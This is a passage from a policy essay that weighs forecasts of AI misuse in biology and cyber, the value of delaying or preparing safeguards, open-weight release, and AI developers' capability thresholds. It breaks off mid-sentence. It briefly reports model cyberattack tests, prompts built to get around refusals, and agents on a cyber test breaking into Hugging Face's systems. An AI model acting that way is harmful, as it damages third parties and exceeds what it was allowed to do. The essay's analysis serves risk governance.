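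The institute also asked how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median among all 77 was 0.3 percent, but they disagreed so widely that the choice of estimate could decide the policy. A quarter of them said 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter said 1 percent or more. For a $1 trillion outbreak, those two figures imply expected losses of $50 million and $10 billion a year. A $100 million safeguard would cost more than it could save at the lower figure, but at the higher one it would break even by removing a hundredth of the risk.

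Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. Parry and colleagues note that the answers also moved closer together. By then the respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, so some of them may simply have moved towards the group.

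The respondents also considered an imaginary repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25 percent of the AI group succeeded and only 5 percent of the internet group did, which is a fivefold uplift, the median probability of an outbreak was 0.7 percent. If half the AI group succeeded, it was 1.3 percent. (Parry and colleagues do not specify whether the 0.7 percent comes from all 77 people or from the 65 who answered twice.)

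These answers roughly fit a simple model of the risk. Suppose that, of the original 0.3 percent, 0.1 percentage points grow in proportion to novices' success and 0.2 stay fixed, because they come from laboratory accidents or from people who already have the skills. A fivefold increase in novices' success then gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7 percent, and a tenfold increase gives 1.2 percent, close to the 1.3 percent in the survey. Medians needn't combine this way, but under this model someone could expect a fivefold increase in novices' success and still think the overall risk would only about double.

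### Forecasters who expected too little

In an earlier study, forecasters made the opposite mistake. In 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters answered questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the chance of a man-made epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants thought AI wouldn't do so until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

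Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was now five times as high. But Parry and colleagues' panel, which answered after o3 had reached that level, again gave a median of 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the panels and questions differed, but it suggests caution about forecasts that depend on an imagined breakthrough. Once a model has passed a test, people may reasonably decide that the test meant less than they had assumed.

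The forecasters in one study expected models to take longer than they did to do well on a written test, while the forecasters in the other overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. If this pattern is general, a forecast that AI will soon reach some test score deserves more weight than a forecast that attacks will become much more common once it does. But two studies are too few to establish the pattern, and newer models might help novices far more than the 2025 models did.

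The 2025 study also asked experts to forecast the risk with and without safeguards. The median expert put it at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to get around and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An official can use the difference, 0.85 percentage points, in a break-even analysis. For a $1 trillion epidemic, that reduction in risk is worth $8.5 billion a year. But the difference is no easier to check than the forecasts themselves.

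### GPT-2 and election deepfakes

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger and larger versions over the next nine months. When it released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

The feared surge of fake news didn't come even after November, when anyone could download the full model, so the delay alone doesn't explain its absence. The warning was wrong about GPT-2 but less wrong about the technology in general, since by 2024 OpenAI was shutting down covert propaganda campaigns that used its later models. It found little sign, though, that AI had won those campaigns larger audiences.

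Warnings about the 2024 elections had a similar outcome. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. The misuse was real, though Casado noted that nobody had shown that deepfakes swayed the presidential election. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections that year and found that half involved no intent to deceive.

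This evidence counts against the more dramatic predictions, but it can't rule out a small effect on votes, which would be hard to detect. Meanwhile, people were using similar tools to make sexual images of others without their consent, the case in which Kapoor and colleagues had found considerable marginal risk. Forecasters can therefore correctly predict that people will misuse a tool but misjudge who will suffer most from it.

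### Cyberattacks

Forecasts about cyberattacks can be checked sooner, because testers can build a realistic target and real attacks happen every day. Capability also rose faster than forecasters expected in this area. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measures the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete reliably by how long a human expert would need to do them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and models released that spring then exceeded its projections. The shorter doubling time implies growth of nearly six times a year, rather than about 2.8 times.

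The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, though in only three of ten attempts. An OpenAI model soon did the same, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two newer OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, without human help.

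The tests were easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that in December the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. After the April test, the institute had warned that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

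Observed harm rose later and less clearly than capability. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. Early in November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast an unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had still not seen exploitation of software flaws increase in step with their discovery.

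Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This may be a warning starting to come true, but AI-assisted attacks can also become more common just because attackers switch tools. The NCSC added that the attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness, and that AI was making them faster, cheaper and more persistent. Establishing marginal risk would require showing that successful attacks or losses had grown overall. Many of the attackers were also using cheap open models or access from illegal resellers, so test results for the strongest models may not explain the rise.

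Test results seem to be a better guide to misuse in cyber than in biology, because a model does much the same work in a simulated cyberattack as it would in a real one, while a written biology test leaves out the laboratory work.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A few cases can't show how often serious warnings turn out to be right. The best-known attempt to count false alarms covers environmental and health regulation. In a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They concluded that only four were cases of needless regulation, including the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it. The agency's collections of case studies, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*,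 also describe many missed warnings, such as those about asbestos, which officials neglected for decades.

These findings suggest that critics have exaggerated the number of false alarms, but four in 88 is not the chance that a new warning is false. Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics had chosen to publicize, and they did not count an alarm as needless regulation if governments had ignored it. The agency chose many of its case studies because the hazards had turned out to be real. False alarms are also hard to discover after a ban, since people stop using the product and researchers lose interest in it. A fair count would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew which would prove true.

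Even a reliable count of unnecessary restrictions wouldn't show that governments had been too cautious. If a missed risk does nine times as much harm as a needless restriction, acting is justified once the probability of the risk exceeds 1 in 10. When a government acts on risks just above that threshold, nearly nine out of ten of its restrictions will prove unnecessary, but it will still have been right to impose them.

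False alarms can also draw attention away from real dangers. *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) argues that warnings of technological doom in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamic extremist terrorism. It is hard to know how much difference the warnings made, but any attention they diverted should count as a harm of false alarms.

### Making forecasts answerable

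Forecasts of misuse would be easier to judge if people separated the claims they contain. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes three stages for assessing whether people are likely to misuse an AI system in a particular way. At the plausibility stage, testers find out whether the system can do the harmful task even once. At the performance stage, researchers measure how well it does the task, at what cost, and how it compares with other methods. At the observed use stage, investigators look for people who are using the system this way.

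Recent evidence on terrorism fits these stages. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for the U.S. Congress, got viable plans for attacks from four leading chatbots. This establishes plausibility but not performance, because it doesn't show that the plans were better than those terrorists could have made without AI. Former members of the armed group Boko Haram also told Juelich in interviews that they had begun using AI years ago, which is evidence of observed use, though not of biological weapons.

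Each stage of Goldstein and Sastry's framework has a weakness. If testers fail to get a system to do something, a better prompt or extra software might still succeed, so they suggest a safety margin for systems that come close. Observed use is hard to measure because attackers hide it, and for a pandemic, this evidence would come too late to help. The framework has no formula for turning the three kinds of evidence into a probability, but two people can use it to find where they disagree. For example, one may doubt that a model can help at all, while the other doubts that anyone will use it.

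The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues including Juelich, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI may happen, whether the attack is cyber, biological or chemical. A hypothetical prediction that the attackers will use an open model, for example, would be wrong if they used a commercial chatbot. Publishing such predictions beforehand makes it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that the attack proved them right. But nobody can test the predictions if no attack happens, and they don't show how likely an attack is.

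Forecasts with dates can be checked earlier. In its *Cyber chief* announcement of November 2026, the NCSC warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. By late 2028 people will be able to tell whether the warning was right, if they agree on how much AI an attack must involve to count as AI-powered.

For biology, the most useful forecasts may be those about a repeat of the laboratory trial. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in a 2030 one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tying plans to concrete, observable triggers, and a repeat of the trial could provide one. If 25 percent of the AI group succeeded and the internet group stayed at 5 percent, the respondents' forecasts for the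 trial would have been far too low, and according to their earlier answers, the chance of a major outbreak would have more than doubled. A government could decide now which safeguards it would require in that case.

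## Whether safeguards can wait for evidence

A government that waits for a repeat of the laboratory trial before adopting new safeguards accepts whatever risk there is until the results arrive. It can then act on the results only if somebody has already built the safeguards and a company still controls the model.

### Paying to decide later

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Similarly, a traveler who isn't sure she will need a flight may pay extra for a refundable ticket so that she can decide when she knows more. Sunstein's second principle is that when some outcomes would be catastrophic, regulators should take special precautions against the worst ones.

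Suppose a company is about to offer a model on its own servers, and there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous. A dangerous model creates a 1 in 500 chance each year of a $1 trillion outbreak, which is an average loss of $2 billion a year. A filter would remove the risk. It costs $20 million to build and $300 million a year to run, mostly because it wrongly refuses useful questions. A study lasting one year will establish whether the model is dangerous. (All of these numbers are invented.)

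The company could build the filter before release, run it from the first day, and switch it off if the study finds no danger. The expected cost over two years, in millions, is 20 + 300 + 0.1 × 300 = $350 million. If the company instead builds the filter but leaves it off until the study ends, it saves the first year's running cost but accepts an expected loss of $200 million that year, so the total is 20 + 200 + 30 = $250 million. If it builds nothing until the study finds a danger, and building takes six months, a dangerous model also runs without the filter for half of the second year, and the total is about $317 million.

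The best choice changes with the probability that the model is dangerous:

| Expected cost over two years, in millions of dollars | 1% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on now, off if the study clears the model | 323 | **350** | **380** |
| Filter built now, on only if the study finds danger | 43 | **250** | **480** |
| Filter built only if the study finds danger | 32 | **317** | **634** |
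| Filter on now and never removed | 620 | **620** | **620** |

With these numbers, waiting is cheapest if the probability is below about 2 percent, preparing is cheapest between 2 and 15 percent, and acting now is cheapest above 15 percent. Preparing does well over a wide range because building the filter costs much less than running it.

The last row of the table is for a filter that stays on whatever the study finds, perhaps because a law requires it and nobody repeals the law. At 20 percent, a removable filter is worth switching on at once, but a permanent one is worse than preparing and waiting for the study. So irreversible harm can be a reason to act, but it can also be a reason to wait if regulation would cause it. Sunstein makes the same point when he warns that irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides of a problem and that regulation itself may cause them.

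The example favors waiting because it assumes the study always gets the right answer. If the study missed half of the dangerous models, the cost of preparing at 10 percent would rise from $250 million to $335 million. Hong and colleagues' trial would probably have missed even a doubling of novices' odds of success. There would be no reason to wait for a study that could not change anyone's decision.

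The averages also obscure the risk the company takes in the first year. If it leaves the filter off, there is a 1 in 5,000 chance of a $1 trillion outbreak before the study is finished, and nothing the company does in the second year could undo that outbreak. The filter would cost $300 million and remove an expected loss of $200 million. Someone who follows Sunstein's second principle might pay the extra $100 million.

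One of his grounds for that principle is that people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. That is a reason to calculate the expected value properly, but not to pay more than it. His other ground is the distinction between known odds and real uncertainty, which is a better reason to pay extra here because nobody has measured the 1 in 500. He also warns that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

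### What the laboratory trial taught about timing

Luca Righetti, who helped run Hong and colleagues' trial, argues in an article for METR that rigorous studies don't fit commercial release schedules. The trial took a team of four more than a year. AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release, and four new leading models came out during the trial.

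Money was a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two well-known sets of biology test questions, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. In the invented example, a perfect study is worth up to $150 million, because without it the company's cheapest choice would be to leave the filter off for both years, at an expected cost of $400 million. Even the study that misses half of the dangerous models is worth $65 million. Righetti thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such trials.

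He proposes a trial about twice a year that would cover several models at once. Companies would keep running quick tests on every model, and the trial would check whether those tests were still a good guide. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. Nine months after the first results, however, a repeat with newer models was still only planned.

Righetti also distinguishes between when a company should start developing safeguards and when it must have them working reliably. Recent filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts only after a trial has found a danger must leave its model unprotected for those months, withdraw it, or rush the work. Companies should therefore start building safeguards on weaker evidence than is needed to require them.

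This distinction resolves part of the dispute between the precautionary and evidence-first positions. Someone who thinks critics must show added risk before a government imposes a filter can still agree that a company should have one ready, since building it doesn't restrict users. But the cost isn't trivial for a startup, and a company that has built a filter may be reluctant to switch it on when it's needed.

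A filter that has never run is also likely to work badly. Righetti favors some early use because stress tests and customers' complaints help a developer's models refuse fewer legitimate scientific questions. A company could learn part of this by running the filter silently and recording what it would have blocked, but it would not learn how attackers respond to a refusal.

Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards. He does not extend this to releases that nobody can roll back, or to cases where the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the next trial is too far off.

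### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that finds a danger in a model on its own servers can stop users from learning more from the model, though it can't undo what they have already learned. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer stop them.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model intended for publication should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than one kept behind a company's controls. They would also judge it by what a well-resourced group could get out of it after further training, since others can then pass the altered version to people with no special skills. Some of the contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

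If the company in the example publishes the weights at the start, the only choice it gets is the one it makes in the first year. If the study later finds a danger, nobody can install the filter on every copy, and the average loss of $2 billion a year continues for as long as people use the model. Preparing helps only if the company holds the weights back until the study is finished.

Some safeguards have to come even earlier, before there is a model to test. Tse and colleagues regard removing hazardous material from the training data as one of the most durable defenses available, because later users can't reactivate an ability the model never acquired. They add that it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information someone gives it later. When deciding whether to remove this material, a developer can rely only on forecasts and on results from earlier models.

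Holding back a model's weights is close to what Sunstein means by buying an option. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then other users got access through the company's servers, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until the weights are published, outside researchers can't examine the model's inner workings, and a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient data to another company can't run the model on its own computers. But the developer can end the delay at any time.

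### How much time a restriction buys

The value of holding back one model depends on how soon people can download another that is just as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on December 3, 2026, the best open model matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

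Other estimates are longer. CAISI (2026), the U.S. government's center for testing AI models, put the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leaders in the spring. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for questions they have seen. The gap also differs by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on cyber tasks than Epoch AI's general average.

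None of these figures measures help with biological weapons, so a lag of three to ten months is only a rough guide for that risk. They also count from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have had equally strong private models earlier.

Even so, the estimates are a problem for anyone who wants to wait for a trial. Hong and colleagues started laboratory work in June 2025 and published about eight months later, in February 2026. If open models lag by four months, open models as good as the ones tested would be available before the results were. A finding of danger would still help governments prepare, but it would come too late to keep models that capable from being released.

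A short lag also limits what a restriction can achieve. If another company will publish an equally capable model in four months, withholding this one prevents at most four months of harm, or about $67 million at the example's rate of $200 million a year. Users also lose less, because they go without an open model of that quality for only four months.

Whether a few months matter depends on what people do with them. Software companies can use the time to fix flaws, as they began to do after Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. It is less clear what a health agency could finish in four months, since new vaccines and factories usually take longer. But if companies protect each new closed model, attackers who rely on open ones stay several months behind, while defenders can keep using the stronger models. Developers of open models can also lengthen the lag by holding back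 their own weights, as Z.AI did for a time.

Governments could try to lengthen it by law. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### The case for waiting, and for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest argument against early restrictions, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue partly that early rules can lock in assumptions about the technology before anyone knows how people will use it. A law might label all AI in insurance or hiring "high-risk," even though the tasks in those fields range from deciding someone's claim to reading text off a scanned form. A law that distinguishes only between fully automated decisions and all others may discourage companies from trying new kinds of human oversight. Companies then organize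 themselves around the law's categories, which makes mistakes in those categories harder to correct.

The other part concerns nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, that training keeps getting cheaper, and that criminals will ignore licensing rules. A country that relies on keeping models scarce may be badly exposed if someone steals the weights. If restrictions leave only a few models in use, one flaw can affect everyone who depends on them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

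They would put more effort into resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. For biological attacks, that means measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which work whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook. They call many such policies "no regret" because the policies would help even if forecasts about AI were wrong. A government can therefore adopt them without waiting for another trial.

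Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a warning in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The U.S. government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

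The encryption case shows that an early rule can obstruct a useful technology and that a government can reverse such a rule. The harm was somewhere between that of the removable filter and that of the permanent one in the example. The case is a better precedent for export controls and bans than for a filter on a narrow set of biology questions, which a company can adjust every week.

Resilience measures may also arrive too late. Bengio and colleagues report that known spending on resilience is small compared with investment in AI, and that there is little evidence so far on which measures work. AI developers have limited reasons to pay for it, since they would bear only part of the losses from a disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that governments have invested too little. They blame a political system in which building resilience requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate, while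 the president alone can issue an order to a few AI companies. These obstacles make it risky to drop safeguards on models in the hope that better defenses will be ready in time.

Existing defenses do not necessarily keep the risk constant. If screening stops 90 percent of attempts and AI doubles the number of people who try, twice as many attempts get through. Nobody knows whether AI would have that effect, but if it did, a defense could work as well against AI-assisted attackers as it does against others and still not be enough.

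The two approaches conflict less than the essays sometimes suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Tse and colleagues, from the developers' side, make resilience part of the threshold, so a model too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once defenses have improved. The approaches conflict mainly over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor count the wide availability of these models as a source of resilience, because it spreads defensive tools and prevents dependence on a few companies, but publishing weights is also irreversible.

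For other safeguards, legislators can reduce the risk of acting too early by giving a rule an expiry date. If a rule lapses after a year unless they renew it, its cost in the example should be closer to $350 million than to $620 million, and its supporters have to make their case again with whatever evidence has emerged. But a rule can also lapse because legislators are busy or divided, even if the danger has turned out to be real.

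## Who must show what under current capability thresholds and laws

The leading AI developers write, publish and apply their own policies on when models need stronger safeguards. Under these policies, a model that reaches a stated level of ability needs stronger protection before release, and sometimes before further training. In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI have applied the stronger protection to models that they had not shown to be dangerous. In cybersecurity, OpenAI declared that a model had reached the highest level in its policy and released it two days later.

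### How a staged threshold works

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company first names a dangerous capability. For biological and similar weapons, this is the ability to give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Staff then run "early warning evaluations" to test how close a model is to that capability. A result above an "alert threshold" means the model may reach the capability before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the capability is the safety margin.

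After an alert, staff judge how close the model is to the capability and draw up a response. If the model has reached it, the company has to protect the model's weights against theft, add safeguards to the public version and write a safety case. An internal body, identified in the framework only as the "appropriate governance function," decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The margin works only if models improve in small enough steps. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test, and that each new model has gained about 10 points on the last. An alert at 50 gives the company one model's warning. But if a model that scores 45 is followed by one that scores 70, the company gets no warning and learns of the danger from a model it has already trained. (These scores are invented.)

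Anthropic tried to set a specific margin in 2023 by requiring its tests to leave room for a sixfold scale-up. It dropped the number a year later because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support one. Google DeepMind's staff may update the alert threshold if they conclude that a model that triggered the alert is still far from the capability and poses acceptable risk. That is reasonable when the test was too easy, but it also lets the people who received a warning decide that it came too early.

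### Computing power, capability and risk

Thresholds can be set on capability, computing power or risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the three.

Computing power is the easiest to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But computing power is a very rough guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer examination.

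A risk threshold limits the probability of harm directly. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider an annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Such limits apply to what people care about, but Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision. They also warn that a company facing a risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates.

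They therefore recommend that companies first choose a risk threshold, use it to help decide how capable a model can be before it needs more safeguards, and then base their decisions mainly on capability.

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI's voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer document explains how OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk, but it doesn't give a maximum acceptable probability. Without one, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the capability threshold is in the right place.

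### Finding the danger or ruling it out

Under a rule-out standard, safeguards apply unless tests show that a model is below the capability threshold, while under the opposite rule they apply only once tests show that the model has reached it. The difference matters for a model that does well on written biology tests but has not been shown to help a novice in the laboratory.

Anthropic adopted a written rule-out standard in October 2024, when the second version of its policy replaced a fixed list of tests with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is looser. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and discuss whether it believes the models have crossed a threshold, but that belief can rest on weaker evidence than an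 affirmative case would need.

The same policy recommends that a developer whose model has crossed a threshold make a "strong argument" that the model won't make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following all such recommendations on its own. It expects to meet the recommendation for its lower biological threshold but does not guarantee it.

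Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to pause development and deployment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the company had promised to do so if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delay in narrower circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a model able to automate AI research, though it may still choose to pause at other times.

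OpenAI's 2025 framework does not clearly adopt either rule. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, weighs all the available evidence and may conclude that a model is below the threshold if its scores on automated tests stay below preset levels. The 2026 document adds that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it could not rule this out, but it does not quite commit the company to doing so again.

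OpenAI also explains why the two rules can lead to different conclusions. On some tests, a model that fails probably lacks the capability being tested, but one that passes doesn't necessarily have it, as Hong and colleagues' trial illustrated.

Google DeepMind treats a model as acceptable if its assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the capability levels. The early alert partly serves as a rule-out standard if the margin between the alert and the level is wide enough. In April 2026 the company added lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe, including one for biological and similar weapons, so some safeguards now apply earlier.

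All three companies compare at least some capabilities with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's biological threshold refers to the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's higher one gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline, and Google DeepMind's refers to a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, a company can't call each new model harmless just because the last one was nearly as capable.

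Companies may also consider rivals' models when deciding how strong their own safeguards must be, so a careless developer can lower the standard that more careful ones have to meet. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may treat a rival's weaker safeguards as evidence that its own model adds little risk.

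### Decisions on biological misuse

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of "ASL-3", the third tier of its AI Safety Levels. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold, as it had with earlier models, though it had not established that the model had done so. Part of the evidence came from its own planning trials with novices. The protections include filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

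Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that could carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. Under its framework, a model has High capability if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this and was acting as a precaution.

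Both companies decided before Hong and colleagues published their null result. Their trial used models of the same generation, but whether it puts those models below the threshold depends on how large an effect counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help, which neither company has quantified. A critic who wants proof of uplift before any restriction could cite the trial to argue that the companies had limited useful answers unnecessarily. Anthropic still commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

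The Opus 4 decision can also be criticized from the other side. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said that biological misuse was more likely to come from many users getting around the filters than from stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. This explanation is plausible, but because Anthropic changed the standard just before it had to meet it, the company will find it hard to show that the deadline didn't influence the change.

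In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. That threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that already exist in some form.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred people in the world with the necessary expertise. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold.

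That claim is hard to test in a controlled trial. Researchers would need many well-funded expert teams, some with the model and some with a world-leading specialist, and they could not let any team build the weapon. Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on judgment, as Anthropic's tests of the earlier Mythos 5.1 show. Mythos 5.1 produced weak plans for a dangerous agent, which suggests it could not replace a specialist, but the results of the crop-protection exercise suggest it could.

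The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with Anthropic's judgment but doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt is mainly about the margin. A panel of experts may be right that today's model is below the threshold without knowing how far below it is.

### OpenAI's Critical cyber rating

Something close to a sudden jump happened in cybersecurity that summer. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days.

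A model counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

More evidence followed within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

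The cyber decision therefore began with a failure to rule out the danger and ended 25 days later with a positive finding. The biological decisions of 2025 never reached a positive finding. Testers can let a model attack a browser on an isolated computer, but they cannot let a novice build a pathogen to check whether the threshold was in the right place.

OpenAI's rules for a Critical model were unfinished. Its 2025 framework told staff to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, had pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. On August 18, after Astra had come close to the threshold, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety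 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a new version was on the way. (Before the August announcement, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.)

OpenAI paused only some of its work. It stopped internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, delayed parts of the model's development, and restarted a large training run on August 28. OpenAI can argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then, but it wrote those requirements while deciding whether the model met them. It released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

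The safeguards include more reliable refusals, filters, limited access to the most advanced cyber features, and monitoring that can stop a task. Constantin reported that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing required. In tests with prompts designed to get around the model's training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

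That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

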